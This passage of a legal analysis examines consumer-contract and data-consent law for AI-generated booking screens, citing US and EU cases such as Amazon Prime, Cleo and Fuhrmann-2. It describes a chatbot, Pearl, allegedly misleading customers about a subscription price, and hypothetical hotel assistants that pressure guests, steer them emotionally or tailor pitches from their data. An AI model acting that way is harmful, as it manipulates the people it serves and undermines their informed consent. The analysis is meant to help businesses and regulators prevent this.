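Even a company that knows what was on the screen may be unable to prove who clicked. Rocket Mortgage had a log of a visitor who entered Mark Dobronski's phone number and clicked "Confirm & continue" below a clear notice. Dobronski swore it wasn't him. The visitor had given the name "Testq Testing", and public lookup tools traced the visitor's IP address to an animal shelter. TCPAWorld's *NO FORM, NO FORUM* (2026) reports that the judge ordered a trial only on whether Dobronski or someone acting for him had submitted the form. He didn't dispute that the terms would bind whoever submitted it.

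LeafFilter lost an arbitration motion in Texas in September 2025 because the court was not satisfied that the plaintiff himself had used the company's website, according to the National Law Review's *ARBITRATION DENIED* (2026).

Even a perfect picture of the screen wouldn't prove who was using it, and this problem has nothing to do with AI. A hotel whose guest is logged in and pays with a card in their own name can prove who consented much more easily than a company that collects phone numbers from anonymous visitors.

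### What counted as enough

Companies can still win with fairly ordinary records. In the Sixth Circuit's *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), a man had visited the loan-comparison site LowerMyBills three times. The site had logs of the pages he viewed and the buttons he clicked on each visit, along with screenshots of the layouts. The appeals court could therefore examine the notices next to those buttons, and it sent the case to arbitration.

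The layout was different on the second visit, in February 2021, but resembled the first one again the next day. That suggests the site was running more than one version at once, as companies do in A/B tests, which show different designs to different visitors to see which performs better. Without a log that tied each visit to a layout, the court would have had to guess which one the user saw.

In the Middle District of Pennsylvania's *Hoover v. Cleo AI, Inc* (2026), evidence of which screens users saw helped the company against two users and hurt it against a third. Cleo runs a cash-advance app. Its records showed that two users had clicked "I agree" on a screen with the full terms in 2025, one in April and the other in September, so they have to arbitrate. The third had seen only a 2019 screen with a "continue" button and no explanation of what pressing it would accept, so his claims stay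 in court. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) notes that Cleo has appealed the ruling on the third user. The first two clicked after the lawsuit had begun, so a company with a poor old screen can sometimes fix the problem by asking users to agree again.

A company can sometimes prove which screen a user saw without individual records. The retailer Harbor Freight showed that from the end of October 2024 every visitor to its site saw the same cookie banner until they responded to it. The plaintiff had visited in 2025 and offered no evidence to the contrary. The judge concluded in July 2026 that he must have seen the banner, as Goldman reports in *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration*.

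### One image for every guest

These rulings are the closest precedents for generated screens because different users had seen different things and the judge needed to know what each plaintiff saw. Eventbrite had six notices in use at a time. A hotel whose AI composes every booking screen may have as many versions as guests, and can't use Harbor Freight's argument that everybody saw the same thing. Judge Orrick advised saving an image whenever the design changes, which is inexpensive when changes are rare, but this hotel would have to save one for every guest.

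The hotel could lock the notice so that the AI may not write, change, move or hide it. That would leave the hotel less to prove, but the AI could still put something much brighter beside the notice. The 2021 Eventbrite ruling lets a company rely on a picture that matches the customer's page in every material way. But when Williams-Sonoma argued that its notice had kept the same wording and place, the judge still wanted to see what surrounded it.

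A company that saves only the prompt and the model version can't reliably regenerate the same screen if a user later complains. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, and even with the randomness turned down, small differences in how the servers process a request can change the output. The screen also depends on live data, such as room rates, and on a model that its provider may have withdrawn by the time of a lawsuit. Eventbrite had a similar problem with ordinary software because its engineers could no longer run its pre-2019 phone app to take screenshots.

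Identical output can also look different to two guests. A notice that sits beside the button on a laptop may be below the visible area on a phone. Dark mode changes the colours, which is how Eventbrite explained one picture that the judge had found inadequate. Code that runs after the page loads can cover the notice with a chat bubble or a cookie banner. With A2UI, another company's app may choose the style. The prompt is worth keeping because it helps explain why the AI wrote what it did, but it isn't evidence of what the guest saw.

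### What to store

A screen record is stored evidence of exactly what one user was shown and what that user did. Lawyers already recommend similar records. Proskauer advises businesses to keep timestamped screenshots labelled by version, logs of user actions and a history of changes. The National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026) adds the date and means of each user's acceptance. This advice assumes a manageable number of versions, but AI can compose a different screen for each user, so the record has to contain the screen itself.

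| Item | What the hotel stores | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered image | The whole screen at the moment of the click, with the visible area marked; video if anything moves | That the notice was in view |
| Text | Every word, including button labels, and the version of any linked terms | That the notice named the right button |
| Layout data | Position, size and colour of each element, and whether a box was mandatory or already ticked | That the notice was prominent and the tick was the guest's own |
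| Source of each stated fact | For example, "$360" from the rates database and "best value" from the model | That the price was correct, and who or what made each claim |
| Time | When the screen appeared and when the guest clicked | That the record belongs to this booking |
| Device | Phone or computer, window size, text size, light or dark mode | That the image matches the guest's display |
| User action | Scrolling, ticks, the button pressed and the account used | What the guest did, and that it was the guest |
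| Protection against alteration | A fingerprint of the whole record, lodged with an outside party | That nobody edited the record later |

A record of the user's device can be enough to decide a case. In the Northern District of California's *LWA v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2025), the weight-loss company Noom had no record of the survey that the plaintiff remembered completing in December 2023, but it did have a record of her downloading its app on an iPad and creating an account in September 2024. Noom could then identify the sign-up screen that users of Apple devices saw, and the court ordered arbitration. SimpliSafe offered no such evidence of which button its customers had pressed.

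A website can't take a screenshot of a visitor's display without permission, but it can have the browser send back the finished page, with the position and style of every element, and redraw the screen from that. The redrawn image is a reconstruction, so the hotel should keep the layout data to let an expert check it. If the guest books inside another company's chat app, the hotel may have only the message it sent and would need an agreement with that company to get the rest.

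The fingerprint is a hash like the one in AP2. If the hotel deposits it with an independent timestamping service when the guest clicks, any later edit to the record will be detectable. That would counter a suspicion that the hotel made the picture for the lawsuit. It wouldn't help if the capture software had been inaccurate from the start, so the hotel also needs a witness who can explain how the software works.

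### The privacy cost

Storing the screens is cheap, since 500,000 bookings at 300 kilobytes an image take up about 150 gigabytes. The larger risk is to guests' privacy. A booking screen can reveal who someone is, where they will sleep and on which nights, and perhaps that they asked for a wheelchair-accessible room. If the hotel also stores the chat that led to the screen, the record may contain whatever else the guest mentioned, and anyone who steals the archive gets all of it. In the United States, recording a visitor's session can itself lead to a lawsuit under state wiretapping laws.

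The GDPR requires organisations to prove consent, but also to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A reasonable compromise is to capture the consent screen and only the part of the chat that relates to the offer, mask card numbers before storage, encrypt the rest of the record, and restrict access to people handling disputes.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Target needed a screen from 2014 for a lawsuit filed in 2024, but few regulators would approve of a hotel keeping every guest's screens for ten years in case of a lawsuit. For a single stay, the hotel can delete the record once the time limit for claims has passed. For a membership that renews every month, the original screen may matter for as long as the guest keeps paying. Periodically asking for fresh consent would let the hotel discard older records.

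### What a sample can show

A hotel group that finds all this excessive might check a random sample of screens instead. Suppose it has 500,000 bookings a year, and reviewers check 300 screens at random and find no defects. If *p* is the share of all screens that are defective, the chance of drawing 300 good ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.99 percent. The group can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its defect rate is below about 1 percent. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of screens checked, provided none are defective.

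One percent of 500,000 bookings is 5,000 defective consents. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be anywhere from zero to close to 5,000. If the real rate were 0.5 percent, or 2,500 bookings, a sample of 300 would still contain no defective consents about 22 percent of the time. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 500 bookings, and finding none in 30,000 would lower it to about 50.

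These figures assume that the reviewers notice every defect. If they catch only four in five, the ceiling after 300 clean screens rises to about 6,200. A sample also gives little information about small groups. If 5 percent of guests book on an old phone model, the sample will include about 15 of their screens, and 15 clean screens are compatible with a defect rate of up to 18 percent on that phone. The result covers only the period sampled, so a new AI model or a changed prompt requires a new sample.

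Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether the system mostly works, but a poor way to prove what one guest saw. The hotel could argue that if at least 99 percent of its screens are sound, this guest's screen was more likely than not sound too. That is true for a guest picked at random, but guests who sue aren't a random sample. If 1 percent of screens are defective and a guest who got one is 20 times as likely to sue, about one in six of the people suing saw a defective screen. A guest may also have a screenshot, as Target's customer did, and an average doesn't rebut that evidence. The argument is even weaker under the GDPR, because Article 7(1) requires the hotel to be able to show that this particular guest consented.

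### Variation in class actions

An American class action decides the claims of many people in one case, and it can go ahead only if they have enough in common. A business whose AI composes a different screen for each guest could object that the court would have to examine every screen separately, which might keep a class from forming. Williams-Sonoma had argued that its arbitration agreements raised too many individual questions, but the judge certified the class anyway.

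If a class does form, the variation starts to hurt the business. To remove the guests who agreed to arbitrate, it has to prove what they saw. It will probably fail without screen records, as Williams-Sonoma did. If it has records, it can sort the guests by what they saw, as Cleo did with three users, though this may lead to two sets of proceedings. Goldman thinks the split in the PayPal case is bad for both sides because it raises costs and the risk of inconsistent results.

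Good records also help the guests' lawyers, who can ask for them and find clients by searching for every screen without "$14.99" near the button. But a hotel that kept no records for this reason couldn't prove the valid consents either, and since it has the burden of proof, it could lose those along with the invalid ones.

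## Checking purchases and subscriptions against consumer law

Suppose the hotel fixes its screen so that the terms are in clear black type and the guest ticks an "I agree to the terms" box before pressing "Yes". An American court would probably find that the guest accepted the terms. But the assistant had asked for a card to hold the room two messages earlier, before mentioning the membership. Charging the guest $14.99 a month would probably still break federal law, because the hotel had to disclose the membership's price before it took the card.

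Consumer law is more specific than the contract test. It determines some of the facts a seller must show, when the seller must show them, and, in Europe, the approximate wording of the button.

### Three duties under ROSCA

The hotel's membership is a negative option, where the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay. If the guest does nothing during the free month, the hotel starts charging. The main federal statute on such offers is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a Senate investigation of three companies that signed shoppers up to membership clubs just after they had bought something else. The companies got the card numbers from the shops rather than the shoppers, and the practice brought in more than a billion dollars.

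ROSCA prohibits charging for anything sold online through a negative option unless the seller does three things:

1. It discloses all the material terms in text, clearly and conspicuously, before it obtains the customer's billing information.
2. It obtains the customer's express informed consent before charging the account.
3. It provides a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

The first duty is stricter than the contract rule on notice. Ticketmaster's customers accepted terms behind a blue link, but a link to a page that mentions $14.99 would hardly count as clear disclosure of the price. The statute also requires text, so a hotel assistant that only speaks would need to send the guest something to read.

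ROSCA doesn't define "clearly and conspicuously", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has used several versions of the standard. Its 2025 settlement with Amazon requires disclosures to be easy for reasonable consumers to notice and understand. Many of its other orders use a longer definition, which requires a disclosure to be "difficult to miss" and, on a website or in an app, unavoidable. The hotel's small grey text would probably fail both versions, and so would a price that the guest sees only after opening a "Details" panel.

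Stricter rules apply if another company runs the membership and offers it through the hotel after the guest has started booking. The hotel may not pass on the guest's card details. The other company must collect the full card number itself and have the guest take an additional step that shows consent. An assistant could easily break these rules, because the guest sees one conversation and the model may reuse the card details it already has.

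### How Amazon sold Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and other benefits. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington reproduced the Prime screens in its 17 September *Order* (2025).

Until about October 2022, a customer without saved details chose a delivery option and then entered a card on a payment page. Amazon then showed them a page offering Prime. In one version, a large orange button read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery", and the only other way forward was a link reading "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". Pressing the orange button enrolled the customer in Prime, even if they then abandoned their purchase. Amazon charged the card from the previous page or one saved on an earlier visit.

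The final checkout page had another offer, "Try Prime FREE for 30 days". A customer who pressed it and then changed their mind had to find a "Delete" link in the middle of the page.

The offer page resembled a generated screen in that Amazon personalised it according to the customer's past dealings with the company, their eligibility and the contents of their basket. The wording of the button and the link varied between versions.

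Amazon first argued that ROSCA didn't apply because customers actively accepted the offer when they pressed a button to join Prime, and each later payment merely carried out that agreement. Judge John Chun disagreed. Because customers could cancel at any time, he treated each month as a separate agreement, which the customer accepted by staying silent. The hotel therefore couldn't avoid ROSCA by pointing out that the guest had pressed "Yes".

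The FTC won without a trial on its claim that Amazon took customers' billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Its pictures showed Amazon taking the card on one page and disclosing the terms on the next. Amazon replied that it disclosed the terms at the same time as it obtained consent to *use* the card, but the statute requires disclosure before a company obtains the billing information. The judge concluded that no reasonable jury could side with Amazon on this point. He had explained earlier in the case that a company may still offer to fill in a saved card, as long as the customer gets that choice after the disclosures.

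The judge left the other two duties to a jury, along with whether the disclosures were clear and conspicuous. The FTC had evidence that Amazon called Prime "FREE" four times on the final page, and an internal document that described unintended sign-ups as "an unspoken cancer". Amazon had expert evidence that shoppers understand an orange button beside a plain "No thanks" link. On cancellation, the judge took "simple" to mean readily understood or performed. Members had to confirm three times that they wanted to cancel in Amazon's online process, which it called Iliad, but Amazon had evidence that people could find and complete it.

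A log records whether a business disclosed its terms before collecting the customer's card details, whereas experts can disagree for years about whether a page is clear. If the business collected the details first, improving the disclosure's design or varying its wording for each customer doesn't help, because every version comes too late.

### What Amazon agreed to change

Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the trial began on 22 September 2025 and that the parties settled on its fourth day. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers, so the refund money averages about $43 each. Customers who had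 joined through the disputed pages and barely used Prime were to get their fees back automatically, up to $51.

The court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) also regulates the wording of Amazon's screens:

- The sign-up button has to mention Prime membership, as in "Join Prime".
- The customer must have a clear way to decline, and Amazon can't phrase it as turning down free shipping.
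- Every sign-up page has to show the price and use the word "renews" or something similar.

These rules bind only Amazon, but they are a good indication of what the FTC will accept. If the hotel's assistant composed a membership offer with a button reading "Yes, grab it", the label would fail the first rule because it doesn't name what the guest is joining. "Join the membership" would pass and sound almost as friendly.

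### When a chat asks for the card too early

The assistant may ask for the card before offering the membership in one chat and after offering it in another. A guest who wants a room will expect to give a card, and asking for it early is sensible if the hotel is selling only the room. The problem arises when the assistant adds the membership afterwards and charges it to the same card.

The hotel can fix this by disclosing the membership terms and then asking which card to charge for the membership, with the saved card as one of the choices. This adds one tap for the guest. The same applies to a returning guest whose card the hotel has kept from an earlier stay, since Amazon had to follow the same order of steps even for customers with saved cards.

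Some guests will type a card number into their first message without being asked, and ROSCA has no obvious exception for this. The safest course is to treat the number as given only for the room, and to ask again about the membership once its terms are on the screen.

A chat can also cause trouble through what it tells the customer about the price. JustAnswer, whose payment pages failed the contract test in *Godun*, now faces a ROSCA case over the same kind of subscription. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2026) alleges that nearly all customers arrived through search ads and had to talk to a chatbot called Pearl. After a few questions about, for instance, an itchy pet, Pearl offered "a secure form to join JustAnswer for $5". Once the customer entered a card, the company charged both the $5 and the first month's subscription.

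JustAnswer's subscription has cost between $28 and $125 a month, according to the FTC. The agency also alleges that the company received more than 679,000 complaints in about four and a half years from people who hadn't known they were subscribing. PPC Land's *JustAnswer trapped consumers in hidden subscriptions* (2026) reports that Pearl's message stayed on the screen while customers typed in their card details. According to Michigan Public (2026), the form disclosed the monthly fee in fine print above an orange "Confirm now" button.

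These are only allegations, but if the FTC is right, the hotel could lock every word of its payment form and still mislead the guest by letting the model introduce the form with "Great, let's get you that $360 room!"

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC's Negative Option Rule, in place since 1973, covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do. In 2024, the agency estimated that only 25 sellers were subject to it. The rule does not cover a hotel membership.

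In October 2024 the FTC voted 3-2 for a much broader version, known as the click-to-cancel rule. It would have covered every kind of negative option in every medium and made cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down on 8 July 2025 in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. FTC*, six days before businesses had to comply. The court struck down the rule because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, which it must publish for any rule with an economic effect above $100 million. The court did not hold that the FTC lacked the power to require easy cancellation.

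The FTC started again in March 2026 with *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), an early notice asking the public whether and how to amend the 1973 rule. Comments closed on 13 April. The FTC may now propose amendments or take no further action (Inside Privacy, 2026). It does not appear to have proposed any yet. Any new rule it adopts will replace the wording requirements in Amazon's settlement.

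None of this weakens ROSCA, which is an act of Congress. The FTC and state attorneys general continue to enforce it, mainly by seeking refunds, penalties and court orders. In August 2026 a bill-payment company agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle claims that included ROSCA violations, according to the law firm Wiley's *Consumer Protection Download* of 25 August 2026. In October the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer, partly over its disclosure of how to cancel automatic refills, according to the 13 October issue.

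Card networks have their own rules. Visa requires a merchant that offers a free trial to send the cardholder a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge, Rijo reports. For the hotel's 30-day trial, the link would be due by about day 23. An assistant that didn't send it by then would break Visa's rule even if the consent screen had no faults.

### California's stricter rules

Several states and cities go further than ROSCA. New York City's click-to-cancel rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, requires companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

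California's Automatic Renewal Law, the best-known strict example, is unusually specific about how a screen must look. The seller must put the renewal terms close to the request for consent and clearly draw attention to them, for instance by using larger type than the surrounding text or a contrasting colour or font. The hotel can't rely on the contrast between its pale grey text and the black heading, because grey that fades into the background draws attention away from the terms.

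Amendments in force since July 2025 require express affirmative consent to the renewal terms themselves, so one "Yes" to "Book for $360?" is unlikely to be enough. It is safer to add a second control, such as an empty tick box beside "Membership: free for 30 days, then $14.99 a month until you cancel". The seller also may not add information that undermines the customer's ability to consent. A model trained to be enthusiastic could break this rule by adding a line such as "Don't worry, it's free!"

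The same amendments require the seller to keep proof of the consent for three years, or until one year after the contract ends if that is later. So if a guest stays a member for five years, the hotel has to keep the proof for six.

Customers also sue under the California law. The *Larson v JustAnswer* complaint (2025), a proposed class action by Linda Larson, combines an Automatic Renewal Law claim with claims for misrepresentation and unjust enrichment.

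### The words on a European order button

The hotel's original screen has a more basic problem under Article 8(2) of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, which applies when a consumer places an online order that involves paying. Directly before the order, the trader must show the main features of the purchase, the total price and, for a subscription, how long it lasts. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or use an equally unambiguous phrase. Otherwise, the contract does not bind the consumer.

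The leading case is *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), in which a customer used Booking.com to reserve four double rooms at a hotel on the German coast. He pressed "I'll reserve", entered his details and then pressed a button labelled "Complete booking". He never turned up, and the hotel wanted €2,240 in cancellation fees. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that only the words on the button count in deciding whether the obligation to pay was clear, so the hotel couldn't rely on the rest of the page. It left the German court to decide whether people necessarily associate the German word for "booking" with a duty to pay.

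Under that test, the hotel's "Book for $360?" above a large "Yes" probably fails, even for the room, because the price, though in enormous type, isn't on the button. This reverses the American result, in which the room was the hotel's strongest claim. A European guest who pressed "Yes" and never arrived would probably owe nothing.

*Conny* (2024) extends the rule to payments that may never fall due. The company Conny helped German tenants recover excessive rent and charged a fee only if it succeeded. The court held that the button had to make the obligation to pay clear, even though that obligation depended on a later event. The hotel's membership is similar, since the guest owes $14.99 only if they do not cancel during the free month. A button reading "Start my free month" would therefore be a poor choice, because it does not mention payment.

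In *Conny*, the landlords, not the tenant, raised the faulty button to try to defeat the company's claim against them. The court pointed out that a consumer can choose to keep the contract despite the defect, so only the trader is disadvantaged. The guest can insist on the room or refuse to pay for it.

The table applies the rule to labels the hotel's assistant might write. The results are predictions, and a national court would look at how people ordinarily use the words in its own language.

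| Button label | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Fails | The label doesn't mention payment |
| "Yes, grab it" | Fails | "Grab" suggests getting something, not paying for it |
| "Reserve my room" | Probably fails | People often reserve things without paying |
| "Complete booking" | Uncertain | The German court had to decide this in *Fuhrmann-2* |
| "Pay $360 now" | Passes for the room, doubtful for the membership | It mentions payment, but only today's |
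| "Order with obligation to pay" | Passes | These are the directive's own words |

The European Commission's 2021 guidance gives "buy now" and "pay now" as acceptable labels and warns against "confirm" and "order now". A deployer could therefore keep a short list of approved labels and let the model choose only from that list. It would need a separate list for each language, because a model translating "Pay now" into idiomatic German or Polish might pick a label that makes the obligation to pay less clear, and the deployer's staff may not speak the language well enough to notice.

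The rule is one of the easiest for a generated screen to meet, provided the deployer doesn't let the model rewrite the button. A trader can comply by changing two or three words, and software can check them. The rule can still seem excessively formal, since a guest who saw "$360" in huge letters and pressed "Yes" surely knew that the room cost money.

Even when the order button is labelled correctly, consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online contract, though not from a hotel booking for specific dates. In *Sofatutor* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a customer who takes a free trial can use this right only once, provided the trader stated clearly and explicitly at the start that the trial would become a paid subscription. If the $14.99 appeared only in small grey text, the guest could probably withdraw again when the charges began. Since June 2026, traders have also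 had to provide an online withdrawal function labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and a model shouldn't reword that label either.

### Current and coming rules in the UK

The United Kingdom still has its version of the European button rule in its 2013 regulations. *AI shopping agents*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives "Buy now" as an example of a suitable label. British courts may take account of *Fuhrmann-2* and *Conny* but don't have to follow them, because both were decided after the UK had left the EU's legal system. A British judge could therefore consider the "$360" above the button as well as the button itself, though the hotel would be unwise to count on that.

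The duty falls on the business that enters into the contract with the consumer. If the hotel sells rooms inside another company's chat app, it can lose the contract because of a label that the app's AI wrote. CMS thinks the app's provider might breach the UK's general ban on unfair commercial practices if the app's design prevents sellers from complying. Still, the hotel would do better to negotiate control of the button in advance.

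The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains new rules for subscriptions, but they are not yet in force. The government first aimed for spring 2026 and then for autumn 2026. The law firm Bristows now gives spring 2027 as the expected date.

When they start, a trader will have to present the key facts about a subscription together, apart from other information, and in a form that the customer can read without following a link. For the hotel, those facts include the free month, the $14.99 and how to cancel. A block of fixed text beside the button would do this well, whereas a conversation that mentions the trial in one message and the price in another would fail to keep the facts together.

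The trader will also have to send a reminder before a free trial turns into a paid subscription, and further reminders while the subscription continues. The customer will get a new 14-day cooling-off period when the paid term begins, and a customer who signed up online will be able to cancel online. Bristows advises businesses to make sure their AI agents can handle these reminders as well as the initial sale. If a hotel locks the wording of its consent screen but lets the model write the reminders, the model could produce an email titled "Your perks are waiting!" that doesn't mention the first charge until the last line.

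## Checking consent to the use of personal data

A guest can validly book a room at the hotel, and even become a member, without agreeing to let the hotel share their travel history. In Europe, the GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and consent is one of the six it allows. The hotel doesn't need consent to use the guest's name and dates, because it can't hold a room without them. But it can provide the room without sending the guest's travel history to advertisers, so it will most likely need consent to do that.

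Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same definition. In *Consent under GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data regulators, treats consent as valid only if it meets all four conditions.

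### The box in Planet49

Planet49 ran an online prize draw whose entry form had a pre-ticked box for agreeing to advertising cookies. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because consent requires active behaviour. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity* (2019) explains that nobody can tell afterwards whether a user who did nothing had ignored the message. The court also looked at the history of the cookie rule, which gave users only a right to refuse until the EU amended it in 2009, according to EU Law Analysis (2019).

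The court also held that pressing the button to enter the draw did not count as agreeing to the cookies, because consent has to be specific. Planet49 also had to tell users how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could access them.

The hotel's "Yes" is more like the button for entering the draw than like the ticked box, because the guest did act but was answering a different question.

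### How a generated screen can fail

Bundling is the most obvious way for consent to stop being free. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users agree to location tracking and targeted advertising. Photo editing needs neither, so the consent isn't free. The hotel's screen has the same fault, because a guest can't get the $360 price without agreeing to the sharing.

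That guest could turn down the whole offer and pay $400. But the guidelines treat "substantial extra costs" for refusing as a reason to doubt that consent is free. They don't rule out every incentive, and it is arguable whether $40 is substantial. The hotel can avoid the argument by offering the discount without requiring the data.

The guidelines also treat consent as invalid if inappropriate pressure or influence stopped the person from exercising free will. A chat can apply such pressure in small amounts. A guest can accept by tapping "Yes", but to refuse only the data request, they have to type something like "I'd like the room, but don't share my travel history". The assistant might then mention the upgrades that partners offer and ask whether the guest is sure. Every message could be polite, and the assistant could ask that follow-up question without anyone at the hotel having written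 it.

The EDPB names both tactics in separate guidelines on deceptive design, finished in 2023. It calls a privacy-protective route with needless steps "longer than necessary", and wording that plays on people's feelings "emotional steering". The guidelines were written for social media platforms, but the underlying GDPR principles also apply to a hotel.

For consent to be specific, people should be able to accept one purpose and refuse another. If the hotel's partners want the travel history both to arrange airport transfers and to target advertisements, the guest should get a separate choice for each. A model instructed to keep the screen short may well merge them. It may also replace both with a warmer, vaguer phrase, such as "to make your next trip even better". That phrase is no clearer than "improving user experience", which the EDPB considers too vague.

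The EDPB's 2026 summary requires a request for informed consent to state who controls the data, the purpose, the type of data and the right to withdraw. Under the longer guidelines, the request should also name any other organisation that will rely on the same consent. Suppose the hotel shares data with an airline, a car-hire firm and a data broker, and the assistant shortens this to "travel partners such as airlines and car hire". That wording gives the guest no reason to suspect that a broker is involved.

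Even rare omissions add up across seven items (the four basic facts and three company names). If the assistant leaves out each item 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 6.8 percent of its summaries will lack at least one (1 − 0.99⁷). With 10,000 booking screens a month, that is about 680 faulty requests.

The GDPR doesn't require every user to see the same words, but a person agrees only to what their own screen described. One hotel guest might read "your past stays with us" and another "your travel history", which could include flights. If both agree and the hotel's database stores only "yes", the hotel may send its partners more of the first guest's data than that guest agreed to. The hotel would need to store what each guest agreed to, as well as the proof of consent that Article 7(1) requires.

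Chat also makes it harder to get an unambiguous answer. Silence doesn't count as consent, nor does scrolling down a page. If the assistant describes the room, the price and the data sharing in one message, and the guest types "ok, is breakfast included?", the "ok" may accept everything or may mean only that the guest has read the message. The EDPB would accept an unusual gesture, such as swiping a bar, if the screen explains that swiping means agreeing to a particular use of particular information. A chat could meet the same standard with a button that states what the guest is agreeing to.

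Some travel histories include data to which the GDPR gives extra protection. For example, a record of a wheelchair-accessible room may reveal something about a guest's health, and a pilgrimage may reveal their religion. An organisation that relies on consent to use such data needs explicit consent, meaning an express statement such as "I agree to share this", so a "Yes" under a room price is not enough.

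### Taking consent back

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If the guest agreed with one click, the EDPB expects withdrawal to be about as easy. Once the guest withdraws consent, the hotel must stop the processing that relied on it.

The generated screen on which a guest gave consent may no longer exist when they want to withdraw it. A guest who returns in six months may find a different layout, or an assistant that can't identify "the thing I agreed to". The hotel could solve this with a permanent switch for withdrawing consent on the guest's account page. The assistant should also act on "stop sharing my travel history" at once, without asking why or listing the benefits the guest will lose.

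### Equal choices in California

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), by contrast, a business may generally sell or share an adult's data until that person opts out. The law requires consent in narrower situations, such as when a business wants someone who has opted out to opt back in. Agreement obtained through dark patterns doesn't count as consent. The statute defines a dark pattern by its effect, as an interface that substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

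A reviewer can check a screen against California's regulations, under which the route to the more private option must not be longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the route to the less private one. A banner that offers "Accept all" and "More information" fails, because refusing takes an extra step. A banner with "Accept all" and "Decline all" would offer an equal choice.

The designer's intent is relevant under the regulations but not decisive. An interface may be a dark pattern even if the business didn't intend it, particularly if the business knows about the effect and doesn't fix it. Deliberate ignorance can also count against the business. So the hotel can't win just by showing that nobody told the assistant to hide the option to refuse, and it would be unwise to avoid reading its own records of the screens.

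In March 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) announced that American Honda Motor Co. would pay $632,500 to settle claims under the CCPA. One claim concerned the cookie settings on Honda's website. Visitors had to take two steps to turn advertising cookies off (move a switch, then press a button to confirm) but only one to turn them back on (press "Allow all").

The settlement also covered other conduct, including demands for too much personal information from people who were trying to opt out. Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* reports that Honda paid $382,500 of the fine over the rights of 153 consumers, which is $2,500 each, the maximum for an unintentional violation. The remaining $250,000 covers everything else, so the fine doesn't include a separate amount for the extra click. Simpson Thacher's *California Regulator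 Fines Honda $632,500 for Privacy Violations* (2025) calls the total remarkable for a case that affected fewer than 200 Californians.

Honda did not admit liability, as ZwillGen (2025) notes, and no court tested the agency's reading of the rule. Even so, the agency pursued a difference of one click. The difference is much bigger in the hotel's chat, where the guest accepts with a tap but has to refuse by typing a sentence and perhaps answering a follow-up question.

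### Using data to ask for data

An AI can write a request for consent differently for each guest. It might mention family discounts to a parent and airport lounges to somebody who flies every week. This requires using the hotel's data about the guest before the guest has agreed to anything. If the hotel personalises a request for permission to personalise its messages, it is already doing what it is asking permission to do.

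In the travel-history request, the hotel may already hold the history lawfully, because it needed the records to manage earlier stays, and it now wants permission to share them. But picking the most persuasive pitch is a new use of those records, which also needs a legal basis. A "yes" to that pitch doesn't supply one, because consent has to come before the processing it covers.

Two European laws may apply in turn. The ePrivacy Directive governs access to the guest's device, such as reading a cookie that stores recent searches. Such access generally requires consent unless it is necessary for a service the guest asked for. The GDPR then governs what the hotel does with the data it collects. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wants the EU to preserve this division. If the assistant reads the device to find a good argument for consent, it may break the ePrivacy Directive before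 the GDPR becomes relevant.

A legal basis other than consent can cover some tailoring. The hotel can rely on the booking to show prices for the dates the guest typed. It may also be able to rely on legitimate interests if it has a genuine interest, needs to use the data to pursue it, and fairly balances it against the guest's own interests and rights. The guest can object to this use. Legitimate interests would probably cover writing the request in the guest's language, enlarging the text for someone who uses large type, or not repeating a request the guest has already refused.

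The hotel probably couldn't rely on legitimate interests to search a guest's travel history for the argument most likely to persuade them. It has an interest in getting more guests to agree, but few would expect it to study their past trips for that purpose. The search would also put the consent at risk, since the guest could argue that the pitch was inappropriate influence. If the system uses health or religious details, legitimate interests can't justify the search.

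A useful test is whether the hotel would make the same adjustment if it didn't care about the answer. It would still translate the question, but it would have no reason to mention airport lounges.

However, banning all tailoring would also rule out helpful kinds. Vrecar's *Why AI Shouldn't Decide What We Share with AI* cites research by Biselli, Utz and Reuter in which cookie banners adapted to people's knowledge of privacy led to more informed decisions. The hotel could get much of that benefit without a profile by asking "Short or detailed explanation?" and using only the reply.

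### Software that answers for the user

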